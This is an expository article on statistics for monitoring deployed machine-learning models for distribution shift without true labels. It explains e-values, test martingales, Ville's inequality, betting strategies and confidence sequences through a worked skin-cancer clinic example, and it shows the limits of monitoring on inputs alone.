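# Detecting distribution shift without true labels: anytime-valid monitoring with e-values

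## Distribution shift, missing labels and the problem of repeated testing

Distribution shift is a change in the data a machine learning model receives, relative to the data used to validate it. Such a change can make an accurate model unreliable, and the true outcomes that would reveal the problem often arrive late or never. Monitoring methods try to raise an alarm without them. Anytime-valid monitors bound the probability of a false alarm, however long they run and however often somebody looks at the data. Many use e-values, which are nonnegative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 if no shift has occurred.

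The deployed model f takes an input X and tries to predict its true label Y. The running example is a dermatology clinic, adapted from one in Cobb and Van Looveren's *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2022). The input is a photograph of a skin lesion and the patient's age, and the label is whether the lesion is cancerous. The model either flags the lesion or passes it. The developers validated f on cases from the source distribution, the conditions that held before deployment. In this example, one lesion in eight is cancerous under those conditions, and f flags 90 percent of the cancerous lesions and 10 percent of the harmless ones, so it flags 20 percent of all cases (0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2). After deployment, new cases arrive in a stream, X₁, X₂ and so on.

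Now the flagged share climbs to 30 percent. Something has changed, but we cannot tell from the share alone what changed or whether it matters. Hospitals had this problem in 2020 with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case and found that the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. Some or even most of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct.

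### Kinds of shift, and harm

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y factors as P(X)·P(Y | X) or as P(Y)·P(X | Y). The standard terms for distribution shift describe which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays fixed. For example, the clinic might start serving a retirement community and see more old patients, but the probability of cancer given a patient's photograph and age would stay the same.

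Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the usual example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms as before. The probability of disease given the symptoms therefore rises, and a classifier that learned the old probability now underestimates it.

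Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). If pathologists adopt a broader definition of melanoma, the same photograph is more likely to have a positive label than before. Some papers use the term only when P(X) also stays fixed.

These categories are idealisations. Covariate shift and label shift can hold at once when the input fully determines the label, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Many real changes fit neither category. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) give the example of an epidemic in which the disease becomes more common and also mutates, which changes its symptoms. They add that nobody can verify the covariate-shift or label-shift assumption, and they prefer to classify shifts by whether they are harmful.

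To make that precise, choose a loss ℓ, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. With R_S for the risk on the source distribution, R_T for the risk in deployment and ε for a tolerance that the operator picks, a shift is harmful when

R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε.

Any other shift is benign, however visible it is. The jump in the clinic's flagged share from 20 to 30 percent can be benign. If the share of cancerous lesions doubles to one in four and nothing else changes, f flags 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30 percent of cases and is still wrong on exactly 10 percent of them. But under the pathologists' new definition, the flagged share can stay at 20 percent while the error rate rises.

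The same kind of shift can raise a classifier's error slightly or double it. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate this with two classes drawn as round Gaussian clouds in the plane. When the centres are four units apart, a drop in the share of one class from 70 to 30 percent raises the error of the best source classifier only from about 2 to about 3 percent. When the centres are two units apart, the clouds overlap more, and a rise in the share from 25 to 75 percent doubles the error from about 13 to about 26 percent.

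The evidence from medical images is less clear. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a hospital system in Ontario. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change after a delay. The model's AUROC, a measure of how well its scores rank ill patients above healthy ones, stayed roughly flat. But that figure averages over many diagnoses, and in their simulated shifts the scores for single diagnoses moved more than the averages did, so the model may still have become worse at some diagnoses.

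Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, shifted a chest X-ray classifier's internal representation in directions that its final layer ignores, which left every output unchanged to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six such cases, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. The alarms correctly detected a shift, but they were of no operational use because the outputs were effectively unchanged.

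### Why the labels are missing

If the clinic had a true label for every case, it could count errors. But as Cobb and Van Looveren point out, if the labels were available, nobody would need to predict them.

Some labels never appear. A lesion that the model classifies as benign and no doctor biopsies has no confirmed diagnosis. A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

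The clinic can get other labels by paying a specialist to examine photographs in its archive. The specialist can't examine all of them, so the clinic buys labels for a small sample. Kore and colleagues describe the same constraint in radiology, where software can instead extract diagnoses from the clinical notes. But the shift may affect the software too, which would make these substitute labels unreliable just when the clinic needs them.

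Some labels arrive late. A borrower may take a year to default, and medical outcomes can take days, weeks or months. Some models predict events so far ahead that the labels are effectively unavailable for monitoring. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) starts from this case.

So operators often monitor the inputs or the outputs instead. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that an alarm on the inputs does not show how the shift affects the model. It also does not distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the data.

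### Testing again and again

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the monitor tries to reject. For an input monitor the null hypothesis is usually that the data still follow the source distribution. For a monitor of harm it is that the model's error remains within the tolerance; Podkopaev and Ramdas test a version of this for the running risk, the expected loss averaged over all deployment times so far. In both cases the false-alarm probability is the probability that the monitor *ever* raises an alarm while the null hypothesis is true, and the operator wants it below a chosen level α:

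P(an alarm at some time t ≥ 1) ≤ α.

An alarm can lead the operator to retrain or replace the model, as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out, so false alarms cost money. Staff who receive too many alarms also stop reading them.

An ordinary test at the 5 percent level gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits the false alarm probability only for a single test on a sample whose size the analyst fixed beforehand. Suppose the clinic tests each working day's batch for a departure from the 20 percent flag rate, and nothing has changed. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month of 20 tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. After 60 batches, it is about 95 percent.

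Pooling all the data so far and retesting after each new case slows this down but does not stop it. The slowdown occurs because consecutive tests share nearly all their data. Under the null hypothesis, the peaks of the standardised mean of n observations still grow like √(2 log log n), by the law of the iterated logarithm. This growth is very slow but unbounded, so the statistic eventually crosses any fixed threshold. Statisticians call retesting until that happens "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) repeats the phrase and explains that anyone who stops at the first p-value below α will, in typical cases, reject a true null hypothesis with probability 1.

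In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) simulated standard normal data and tested after every observation whether the mean was zero. By 10,000 observations, the false positive rate was more than twice its nominal level. They were concerned with online experiments that compare two versions of a web page, where samples of that size are common.

Appendix A.1 of Podkopaev and Ramdas isolates the effect in a setting close to risk monitoring. They drew zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and computed a lower confidence bound for the mean at level δ = 0.1. The textbook bound, from the central limit theorem, is

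Z̄_t − z_δ · σ̂_t / √t,

where Z̄_t and σ̂_t are the mean and standard deviation of the first t draws and z_δ is the normal quantile, about 1.28 here. A bound above 0.6 is a mistake, and it is the same mistake that a monitor makes when it reports a rise in error that has not happened. They considered 100 sample sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 20 and 1,000, and checked the bound in two ways.

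The fixed-time check used 100 fresh samples of each size and looked at each sample once. The textbook bound's failure rate stayed near or below the promised 10 percent. The continuous-monitoring check used 1,000 sequences of 1,000 observations, recomputed the bound as data came in, and counted a sequence as a failure from the first time the bound passed 0.6. The textbook bound's failure rate then quickly rose above 10 percent. A second bound, built from a betting argument of the kind behind e-values, kept its failure rate within 10 percent in both checks. The data were very simple, so repeated looking was enough to make the textbook bound fail too often, even without a strange distribution or a badly specified model.

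The classical fix for repeated testing is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error probability δ among the tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways of dividing it so that the shares add up to δ over an unlimited number of tests. The first gives test number i a share of δ/2ⁱ, and the second gives it 6δ/(π²i²). With δ = 0.1, the twentieth test gets a share of about one ten-millionth under the first scheme and about 0.00015 under the second.

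With a look after every 25 observations, the halving scheme's interval does not shrink as data accumulate. The quantile for δ/2ⁱ grows roughly like √(2i·log 2), while the sample size at look i is 25i. The factors of √i cancel, so the margin below the sample mean settles near 0.115, and a rise in error smaller than that could go unreported forever. The polynomial scheme's interval does shrink, but its lower bound stayed below the betting bound throughout, so a monitor using it would raise alarms later. Both schemes allocate part of δ to each look as if it were a new experiment, although each look mostly reuses old data.

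Many deployed detectors compare a sliding window of recent cases with reference data, which makes the uncorrected error rate hard to know. Cobb and Van Looveren note that successive windows share all but one case, so the test statistics are strongly correlated. In their experiments, detectors with the usual one-test threshold had false alarm rates per time step that were orders of magnitude below the nominal bound. An operator then cannot tell what an alarm means and loses power to detect real changes.

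Some industry monitoring also raises false alarms for a simpler reason, mostly because it doesn't account for batch size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. The population stability index, a histogram comparison popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases and on 29 days with batches of 100. The index used ten bins and a fixed cutoff of 0.2. A batch of 50 puts about five cases in each bin, so chance variation alone pushes the index above the cutoff. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which accounts for batch size, averaged fewer than 0.5 alarm days over the same period. Singh's experiment is therefore poor evidence for the 64 percent problem, which is supported by the arithmetic and simulations above.

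### Why not fix the sample size?

The clinic could avoid repeated testing by choosing a number of cases in advance and testing only once, after they have all arrived. But the right number depends on the size of the shift, which the clinic does not know.

By the usual normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 40 cases to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in the flag rate from 20 to 40 percent. It needs about 590 cases for a rise to 25 percent and about 3,500 for a rise to 22 percent. If a clinic plans for a rise to 25 percent and the rate actually rises to 40 percent, it uses a broken model for about 550 cases longer than necessary. If it plans for 40 percent and the rate rises only to 25 percent, it has about a one-in-five chance of noticing. Johari and colleagues describe the same problem in web experiments, where the analyst has to guess a "minimum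 detectable effect" before seeing any data.

In practice, detecting a shift can require a large sample. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients in their X-ray data, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with samples of 500 images. With samples of 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40 percent. A small radiology provider might need months to collect 4,000 images.

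The clinic also cannot add to a sample that turned out too small. In one comparison in *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2024), a paper on testing whether data fit a given model, a fixed-size test with 50 observations rejected every time in one setting but only about 80 percent of the time in another. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, the test cannot be continued, because gathering more data and testing again is the practice that inflates the error.

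Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks at the data, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the sample size in advance. They can also need fewer observations on average than a fixed-size test. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 under the null hypothesis and 0.6 under the alternative. The best fixed-size test with a 5 percent error rate under each hypothesis needs 280 tosses. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test checks after every toss and stops once the tosses are 20 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. It takes about 138 tosses on average if the coin is fair and 139 if the probability of heads is 0.6. If the probability is 0.65, a stronger bias than planned for, the average falls to 76. At 0.55 the average is 235, and both tests miss the bias about half the time.

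Wald's test cannot be used unchanged for monitoring in the clinic, because it requires the exact distribution of the data under both hypotheses and stops permanently once the evidence favours the null hypothesis. A monitor has to keep testing after that point, since a shift may begin later.

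## E-values and e-processes: evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

A monitor that runs for as long as the model does needs a running measure of evidence, such as an e-process, and a fixed threshold for it. An e-process behaves like the capital of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis, one observation at a time, at odds that are fair if that hypothesis is true.

The clinic can play this game with its flags. Its null hypothesis is that each new case has a 20 percent chance of a flag, whatever came before. Write Z = 1 for a flag and Z = 0 for a pass. The clinic starts with an imaginary capital of 1, and each case multiplies that capital by

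1 + b(Z − 0.2),

where b is the size of the bet. With b = 1, a flag multiplies the capital by 1.8 and a pass multiplies it by 0.8. Under the null hypothesis the average factor is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the clinic can't expect to gain. If it nevertheless becomes rich, that is evidence that flags have become more common. A negative b would bet on a fall in the flag rate instead. The clinic can choose any b from −1.25 to 5, since a bet outside this range could leave it with negative capital.

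### From one bet to an alarm threshold

An **e-value** for a null hypothesis is a nonnegative statistic B whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. The clinic's factor is an e-value for "the flag rate is 20 percent". With b ≥ 0 it is also an e-value for "the flag rate is at most 20 percent", because its mean is 1 + b(p − 0.2) when the true rate is p. The same formula works for any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a loss whose mean should be at most 0.2.

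One e-value is enough for a test, by Markov's inequality. Let 1{αB ≥ 1} equal 1 when αB ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise. This indicator never exceeds αB, so

P(B ≥ 1/α) = E[1{αB ≥ 1}] ≤ α·E[B] ≤ α.

A test that rejects the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 1/α therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most α. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20.

To monitor a stream, the clinic needs a condition on each new factor given the past. A **conditional e-value** is a nonnegative statistic B_t with

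E[B_t | the first t − 1 observations] ≤ 1

under the null hypothesis. The clinic's factor satisfies this if the clinic chooses b before it sees case t. The choice may depend on all the earlier cases. The wealth after t cases is the product M_t = B₁·B₂·…·B_t, with M₀ = 1.

A **test martingale** is a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and satisfies E[M_t | the past] = M_{t−1} under the null hypothesis. If it satisfies E[M_t | the past] ≤ M_{t−1} instead, it is a test supermartingale. The product of conditional e-values is a test supermartingale, and the clinic's wealth is a test martingale when the flag rate is exactly 20 percent.

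A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only the data seen so far. An **e-process** is a nonnegative process M with E[M_τ] ≤ 1 at every stopping time τ, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent definition: for each distribution P in the null hypothesis, there is a test martingale that M never exceeds. The term is sometimes used more narrowly, as in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), which requires an e-process to be a supermartingale.

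The broader definition matters when the null hypothesis contains many distributions. An example is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Ramdas and colleagues explain that in this case a gambler who sees all the data has no useful bet that is fair under every distribution at once. One solution is to play a separate game against each distribution and report the smallest wealth, which is an e-process. Another is to discard some information before betting. Monitors based on conformal p-values do this by keeping only the rank of each new input among the earlier ones.

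Markov's inequality covers a single look. Ville's inequality extends it to all looks at once:

P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t ≥ 1) ≤ α.

The proof is short. Let τ be the first time the wealth reaches 1/α, and suppose the clinic stops betting then. Before each case the clinic knows whether it has already stopped. If it has, its capital stays the same. If it hasn't, the next factor has a conditional mean of at most 1. Its expected capital therefore never rises, and after any number n of cases it is still at most 1. But in every run that reached the threshold by then, the clinic holds at least 1/α. So

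1 ≥ E[M_min(τ,n)] ≥ (1/α)·P(τ ≤ n),

which gives P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds when monitoring never ends. For an e-process that is not a supermartingale, the first inequality follows directly from the definition, because min(τ, n) is a stopping time.

Ville proved the inequality in 1939, in a thesis on the foundations of probability. He wanted to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of random sequences, and he used the word "martingale" for the gambler's capital. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Ville showed that a set of infinite coin-toss sequences has probability zero exactly when some martingale grows without bound on every sequence in the set. The term "e-value" dates from 2020, when five researchers who had been using different names for the concept agreed on it in a video call, according to *Hypothesis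 testing with e-values*.

The false-alarm probability is usually somewhat below α, because the wealth jumps past the threshold. With b = 1, the clinic's wealth is between 20 and 36 when it first crosses 20, because the last factor was 1.8. If the null hypothesis is true, the wealth tends to zero in runs that never cross, and the expected final wealth is 1. The probability of crossing is therefore between 1/36 and 1/20, or between 2.8 and 5 percent. A monitor that runs for a limited time has even fewer false alarms. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces Ville's inequality with an exact formula for a finite horizon. When the formula's terms can be computed under the null hypothesis, an operator can use a threshold below 1/α and gain power.

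The bound limits how often alarms occur when nothing is wrong, but it does not give the probability that nothing is wrong once an alarm has occurred. Suppose that at one clinic in a hundred, the flag rate is 40 percent instead of the usual 20 from the first case on, while the other clinics have no change. With the bet b = 1.25, the wealth equals the likelihood ratio between these two rates, so a wealth of 20 turns prior odds of 1 to 99 for a shift into odds of 20 to 99. The probability of a shift is then only about 17 percent.

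### When to multiply and when to average

The product of conditional e-values is itself an e-value because each factor has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given all earlier data. If this bound holds only on average over the earlier data, the product's expected value may exceed 1.

Suppose each patient sends two photographs of the same lesion, and f always gives the same answer for both. Each photograph still has a 20 percent chance of a flag, so each factor is an e-value on its own. But once the clinic has seen the first answer, it knows the second. The product of the two factors is 3.24 after a flag and 0.64 after a pass, and its mean is 0.2 × 3.24 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 1.16. Under the null hypothesis, the expected capital would grow by 16 percent per patient, to about 19 after 20 patients.

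The doubled wealth is the square of the wealth from one photograph per patient, so it reaches 20 when the single-photograph wealth reaches √20, or about 4.5. By the argument about jumps above, this causes a false alarm in 12 to 22 percent of runs, although the operator believes the limit is 5 percent.

Averaging avoids the problem. By linearity of expectation, the average of two e-values has a mean of at most 1, however they depend on each other. The clinic could average the two factors for each patient and then multiply the averages across patients, if different patients' flags are independent. Weighted averages also work if the clinic fixes the weights before seeing the data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* credits Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang with showing that whenever a symmetric rule for combining e-values with unknown dependence gives more than 1, the plain average gives at least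 as much.

But averaging e-values doesn't let evidence build up over successive cases. If the clinic averaged its factors across cases and the flag rate rose to 40 percent, the average would settle at 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.2 and never come near 20. Averaging is useful for combining several monitors that run side by side, or dependent measurements of one case, but the clinic has to multiply the factors from successive cases.

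An analyst who computes a new e-value from all the data after each case may not get an e-process, even if each e-value is valid at its own sample size. For example, the analyst could set the evidence after t cases to 20 if the ordinary p-value p_t is at most 0.05, and to 0 otherwise. At any fixed t, the mean of this statistic under the null hypothesis is at most 1. But an analyst who waits for the first p_t ≤ 0.05 always has evidence of 20 when they stop, so the statistic can still produce the foregone conclusion described in the previous section.

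*Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives a general way to turn a sequence of e-values into an e-process. If positive weights w(1), w(2), … add up to 1, then the sum of w(j) times the j-th e-value, over all j so far, is an e-process. With slowly decreasing weights, this reduces the log evidence by only about log n + 2 log log n after n observations.

### How fast the wealth grows

A bound on false alarms does not guarantee detection. If a clinic always chooses b = 0, its wealth stays at 1 forever, which is a valid e-process but never raises an alarm, even when a shift occurs.

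Suppose the flag rate jumps to 40 percent. Because wealth multiplies, the natural scale is its logarithm, to which each case adds ln 1.8 or ln 0.8. The average gain with b = 1 is

0.4 × ln 1.8 + 0.6 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.101 per case.

This is the **growth rate** of the bet, defined as the expected logarithm of one factor. For independent cases, it is also the long-run slope of log wealth. The alarm threshold for log wealth is ln 20 ≈ 3.00, which it reaches after about 30 cases at this rate. Allowing for the jump past the threshold, the mean time to alarm is between 30 and 35 cases. Single runs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of roughly 20 cases. Six flags in a row at the start are enough for an alarm.

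A slightly larger bet does better. For a new flag rate q, the growth rate is largest at

b = (q − 0.2)/0.16,

which is 1.25 for q = 0.4. A flag then multiplies the wealth by 2 and a pass by 0.75. These are the likelihood ratios 0.4/0.2 and 0.6/0.8, so the best bet reproduces the statistic in Wald's test. Its growth rate is about 0.105. The same rule holds for any null hypothesis and alternative that each consist of a single distribution. The likelihood ratio has the largest growth rate, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the alternative distribution lies from the null distribution.

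| New flag rate | Best b | Growth rate with best b | Cases to reach 20 with best b | Cases to reach 20 with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 0.105 | 29 | 30 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.028 | 106 | 149 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.0074 | 406 | wealth shrinks |

The last row shows why the growth rate is a better guide than the expected wealth. At a flag rate of 25 percent, the factor with b = 1 has a mean of 1.05, so the expected wealth grows by 5 percent per case. But its growth rate is about −0.02, so the wealth tends to zero. A few very lucky runs account for the growing mean. With b = 5 and a flag rate of 40 percent, the expected wealth doubles with every case, but the first unflagged case reduces the wealth to zero.

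The power of a monitor is the probability that it will ever raise an alarm when the null hypothesis is false. With independent cases and a positive growth rate, this probability is 1. With b = 1 and a flag rate of 25 percent, it is only between 32 and 39 percent, by a calculation like the one for false alarms. More data would not help much, because a run that hasn't crossed the threshold early has probably lost most of its capital.

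Some papers use "power" in a weaker sense. In *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) say that an e-value has non-trivial power if its mean exceeds 1 under the alternative. The clinic's bet at 25 percent meets that definition. The property is still useful because a small enough bet on such an e-value always has a positive growth rate. In the clinic's case, reducing b from 1 to 0.31 makes the growth rate positive.

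In 1956, John Kelly proposed that gamblers making repeated bets maximise their expected log wealth. Leo Breiman showed a few years later that this strategy also minimises the expected time to reach a wealth threshold, as the threshold becomes large, which is the property a monitor needs. Ramdas and colleagues add that a bettor who follows this strategy never risks everything on one outcome, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

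All these figures assume that the change comes at the first case. Before the change, the bet b = 1 loses about 0.06 in log wealth per case, so if the change comes late, the monitor has very little wealth left by then. A later section addresses this problem.

### Learning the bet from past cases

The clinic doesn't know the new flag rate, so it can't look up the best b, but it can change its bet after every case. The false-alarm bound holds for any betting rule, even a bad one, as long as the clinic chooses b_t before it sees Z_t.

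The plug-in method estimates the flag rate from the earlier cases and puts it into the formula for b. If the estimate is the raw proportion of flags and the first three cases are all flags, it equals 1, the formula gives b = 5, and a single pass permanently reduces the wealth to zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate. The clinic could, for instance, add one imaginary flag and four imaginary passes to its record. After three flags, the estimate is then 4/8, b is about 1.9, and a pass reduces the wealth by 37.5 percent.

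*Hypothesis testing with e-values* simulates 500 normal observations with variance 1 and true mean 0.3, and tests the null hypothesis that the mean is 0. It compares plug-in bets, which estimate the mean from earlier observations, with bets that use the true mean and bets that always assume a mean of 0.1. The plug-in bets did better than the bets that assumed 0.1, and by the end their log wealth was growing about as fast as it did for the bets that used the true mean. They gained less evidence than those bets from the early observations, when their estimates were still poor.

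A closely related rule skips the estimate and uses the bet that would have maximized log wealth over all the earlier cases. If the cases after the shift are independent and identically distributed, this rule achieves the same long-run growth rate as the best constant bet. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* suggests a default limit on the bet, which is b ≤ 2.5 for the clinic and keeps the wealth from reaching zero.

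The online Newton step, a method from online optimisation, is cheaper to compute because it only adjusts the last bet. After case t it takes the slope of the log factor at the current bet,

d_t = (Z_t − 0.2)/(1 + b_t(Z_t − 0.2)),

which is positive if a larger bet would have earned more. The next bet is

b_{t+1} = b_t + c·d_t/(1 + d₁² + … + d_t²), with c = 2/(2 − ln 3) ≈ 2.2,

moved to the nearest permitted value if it falls outside a fixed range. For a monitor that looks only for rises, the range might be 0 to 0.5. Starting from b = 0, a flag would push the bet to about 1.1, so the limit sets it to 0.5, while a pass leaves it at 0. Later steps become smaller as the sum in the denominator grows. For any sequence of cases, the log wealth falls short of that of the best constant bet in the range by an amount that grows only like log t. But the range itself can be costly. At a flag rate of 40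 percent, b = 0.5 needs about 42 cases to reach 20, against 29 for the best bet.

With the mixture method, the clinic doesn't have to choose a single bet. It divides its initial capital among several bets, lets each part grow separately and adds up the results. The total is a weighted average of test martingales, so it is a test martingale too. Suppose half the capital goes on b = 1.25 and half on b = 0.31. The total is always at least half of what the better bet would have produced with all the capital, so the loss in log wealth is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In the calculation above, that raises the number of cases from 29 to at most 35 at a flag rate of 40 percent, and from 406 to at most 500 at 25 percent. The extra cases seem a small drawback for a monitor that works at both rates, given that b = 1 alone would probably miss the smaller rise.

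When the null hypothesis is a single distribution, a mixture of likelihood ratios equals a Bayes factor whose prior is the division of capital. The false-alarm bound holds for any division the clinic fixes in advance, so the prior need not match what the clinic believes. When the null hypothesis contains many distributions, a Bayes factor is not always an e-value.

### E-values and p-values

A p-value is a statistic p with P(p ≤ u) ≤ u under the null hypothesis for every u between 0 and 1. Small p-values and large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, the reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, though usually a conservative one. The reciprocal of a p-value is generally not an e-value. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, then 1/p has an infinite mean, while an e-value's mean can be at most 1.

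A p-value can be turned into an e-value with a calibrator, which is a decreasing function f whose integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. For example, f(p) = p^(−1/2) − 1 turns p = 0.01 into an e-value of 9. Converting back by taking the reciprocal gives a p-value of 1/9, so the round trip loses most of the evidence.

In *There are natural scores*, the epidemiologist Greenland (2021) objects that this calibrator, which Glenn Shafer used in an influential paper on testing by betting, has no evident justification. He finds a logarithmic score more natural, and he asks for real examples in which a study's goals single out one betting score from all the mathematically possible ones. The objection is strong for calibrators. In monitoring, however, the growth rate at a shift worth detecting gives a reason to choose one bet over another, though someone must still decide which shifts are worth detecting.

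Suppose the clinic has seen 100 cases and 30 flags. If it had fixed the sample size in advance, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.011. Its wealth is 7.5 with b = 1, 1.9 with b = 1.25, and about 10⁻¹² with b = 3. Unlike the p-value, the e-value depends on the alternative that the clinic bet on. If the clinic bets heavily on a rise that turns out to be moderate, the small e-value looks like evidence for the null hypothesis.

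Even the best constant bet in hindsight, b = 0.625, gives only 16.7. The clinic couldn't report that figure as an e-value, because it would have chosen the bet after seeing the outcome. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) explains that, in general, a likelihood ratio is not an e-value if the analyst maximises its numerator over the alternatives. These data would be significant in a single planned test, but they don't yet justify an alarm here, because looking after every case requires stronger evidence.

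In return, the e-value doesn't depend on when the analyst planned to stop. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* illustrates this with eight coin tosses that gave seven heads, including the last five. The p-value for a fair coin is 0.035 if the plan was to toss eight times and 0.078 if it was to toss until five heads came in a row. Someone who has only the data can't tell which is right. The likelihood ratio for a coin with a 75 percent chance of heads, chosen beforehand, is about 8.5 under either plan.

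Dividing 1 by the highest value an e-process M has reached so far gives a sequential p-value, which is valid at every stopping time. This p-value never rises, even if the bettor later loses wealth. A threshold rule gives the same alarms with M or the p-value, but the current value of M also shows when earlier evidence has faded.

### Confidence sequences

So far the clinic has tested a single flag rate. It can instead play the same game against every candidate rate m between 0 and 1 and keep the rates it has not yet refuted:

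C_t = {m : M_t(m) < 1/α},

where M_t(m) is the wealth from betting against m. The sets C₁, C₂, … form a **confidence sequence**. If the true rate is constant, it drops out only if the wealth in its own game reaches 1/α, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most α. With probability at least 1 − α, then, all the sets contain the true rate at once. There is no need to correct for the infinitely many candidates, because only the game against the true rate can cause an error.

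For flags there is a convenient choice of bets. The clinic divides its capital evenly over all alternative rates q from 0 to 1 and bets the likelihood ratio for each. After n cases with S flags, its wealth against the candidate m is

M_n(m) = ∫₀¹ (q/m)^S · ((1 − q)/(1 − m))^(n−S) dq.

With 30 flags in 100 cases and α = 0.05, the confidence sequence runs from about 17 to 46 percent. The textbook 95 percent interval for a single look runs from 21 to 39 percent, which excludes the old rate of 20 percent. The confidence sequence still includes that rate, which is consistent with the modest wealth that the bets above earned on the same data.

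The construction also works for the mean of any quantity Z between 0 and 1, with the factor 1 + b(Z − m). The betting bound in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation is the lower end of a confidence sequence of this kind. If Z is the model's loss on a case and the expected loss is constant, the clinic can raise an alarm when the lower end rises above the largest error it will tolerate. But the clinic needs each case's true label to compute this loss, whereas it can observe flags without labels.

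## What unlabelled data can reveal about labels

An e-process on the flags can show that the flag rate has changed. But the clinic mainly wants to know how many of its patients have cancer and how often f is wrong, and both depend on labels it doesn't have. It can estimate these from unlabelled data only by making an assumption about what has stayed the same, and some changes don't affect the unlabelled data at all.

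### Changes that leave the inputs alone

If pathologists adopt the broader definition of melanoma while the same kinds of patients keep sending the same kinds of photographs, P(Y | X) changes but P(X) stays the same. No monitor that uses only the inputs can detect this change, whatever statistic it computes and however long it runs.

To prove it, let A be the event that the monitor ever raises an alarm. Let P be a distribution of the data under the null hypothesis, and let Q be another distribution that changes the labels but gives the sequence of inputs the same distribution as P. Then:

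1. Whether A occurs depends only on X₁, X₂, … and perhaps on random numbers that the monitor generates itself.
2. These have the same distribution under P and Q, so Q(A) = P(A) ≤ α.

The monitor's power against such a change is therefore no greater than its false-alarm probability. The same is true of a monitor that tracks the model's predictions, confidence scores or internal representation, because f computes all of them from X.

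Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states a version of this limit using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. After n cases, a shift can raise the probability of an alarm by at most the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of the n inputs. If the inputs become correlated while each one's individual distribution stays the same, this distance is above zero, and a monitor may detect the shift.

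Sanderink also tested the limit on images. A monitor that pooled estimated errors over 10,000 photographs detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, which is chance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a similar result in two domains, where pure concept shift changed none of its proxy metrics. The monitors could not have detected these shifts, because their inputs had not changed. Sanderink's stock-market data provide a more realistic test, in which pooled error estimates separated good trading days from bad ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55, while an index based on realised outcomes reached 0.72.

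Researchers who study data streams call a change in P(Y | X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift". *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that without labels one can detect only virtual drift and mixtures of the two. When both distributions change, the monitor still reacts only to the change in P(X), so its alarm doesn't show that P(Y | X) has changed.

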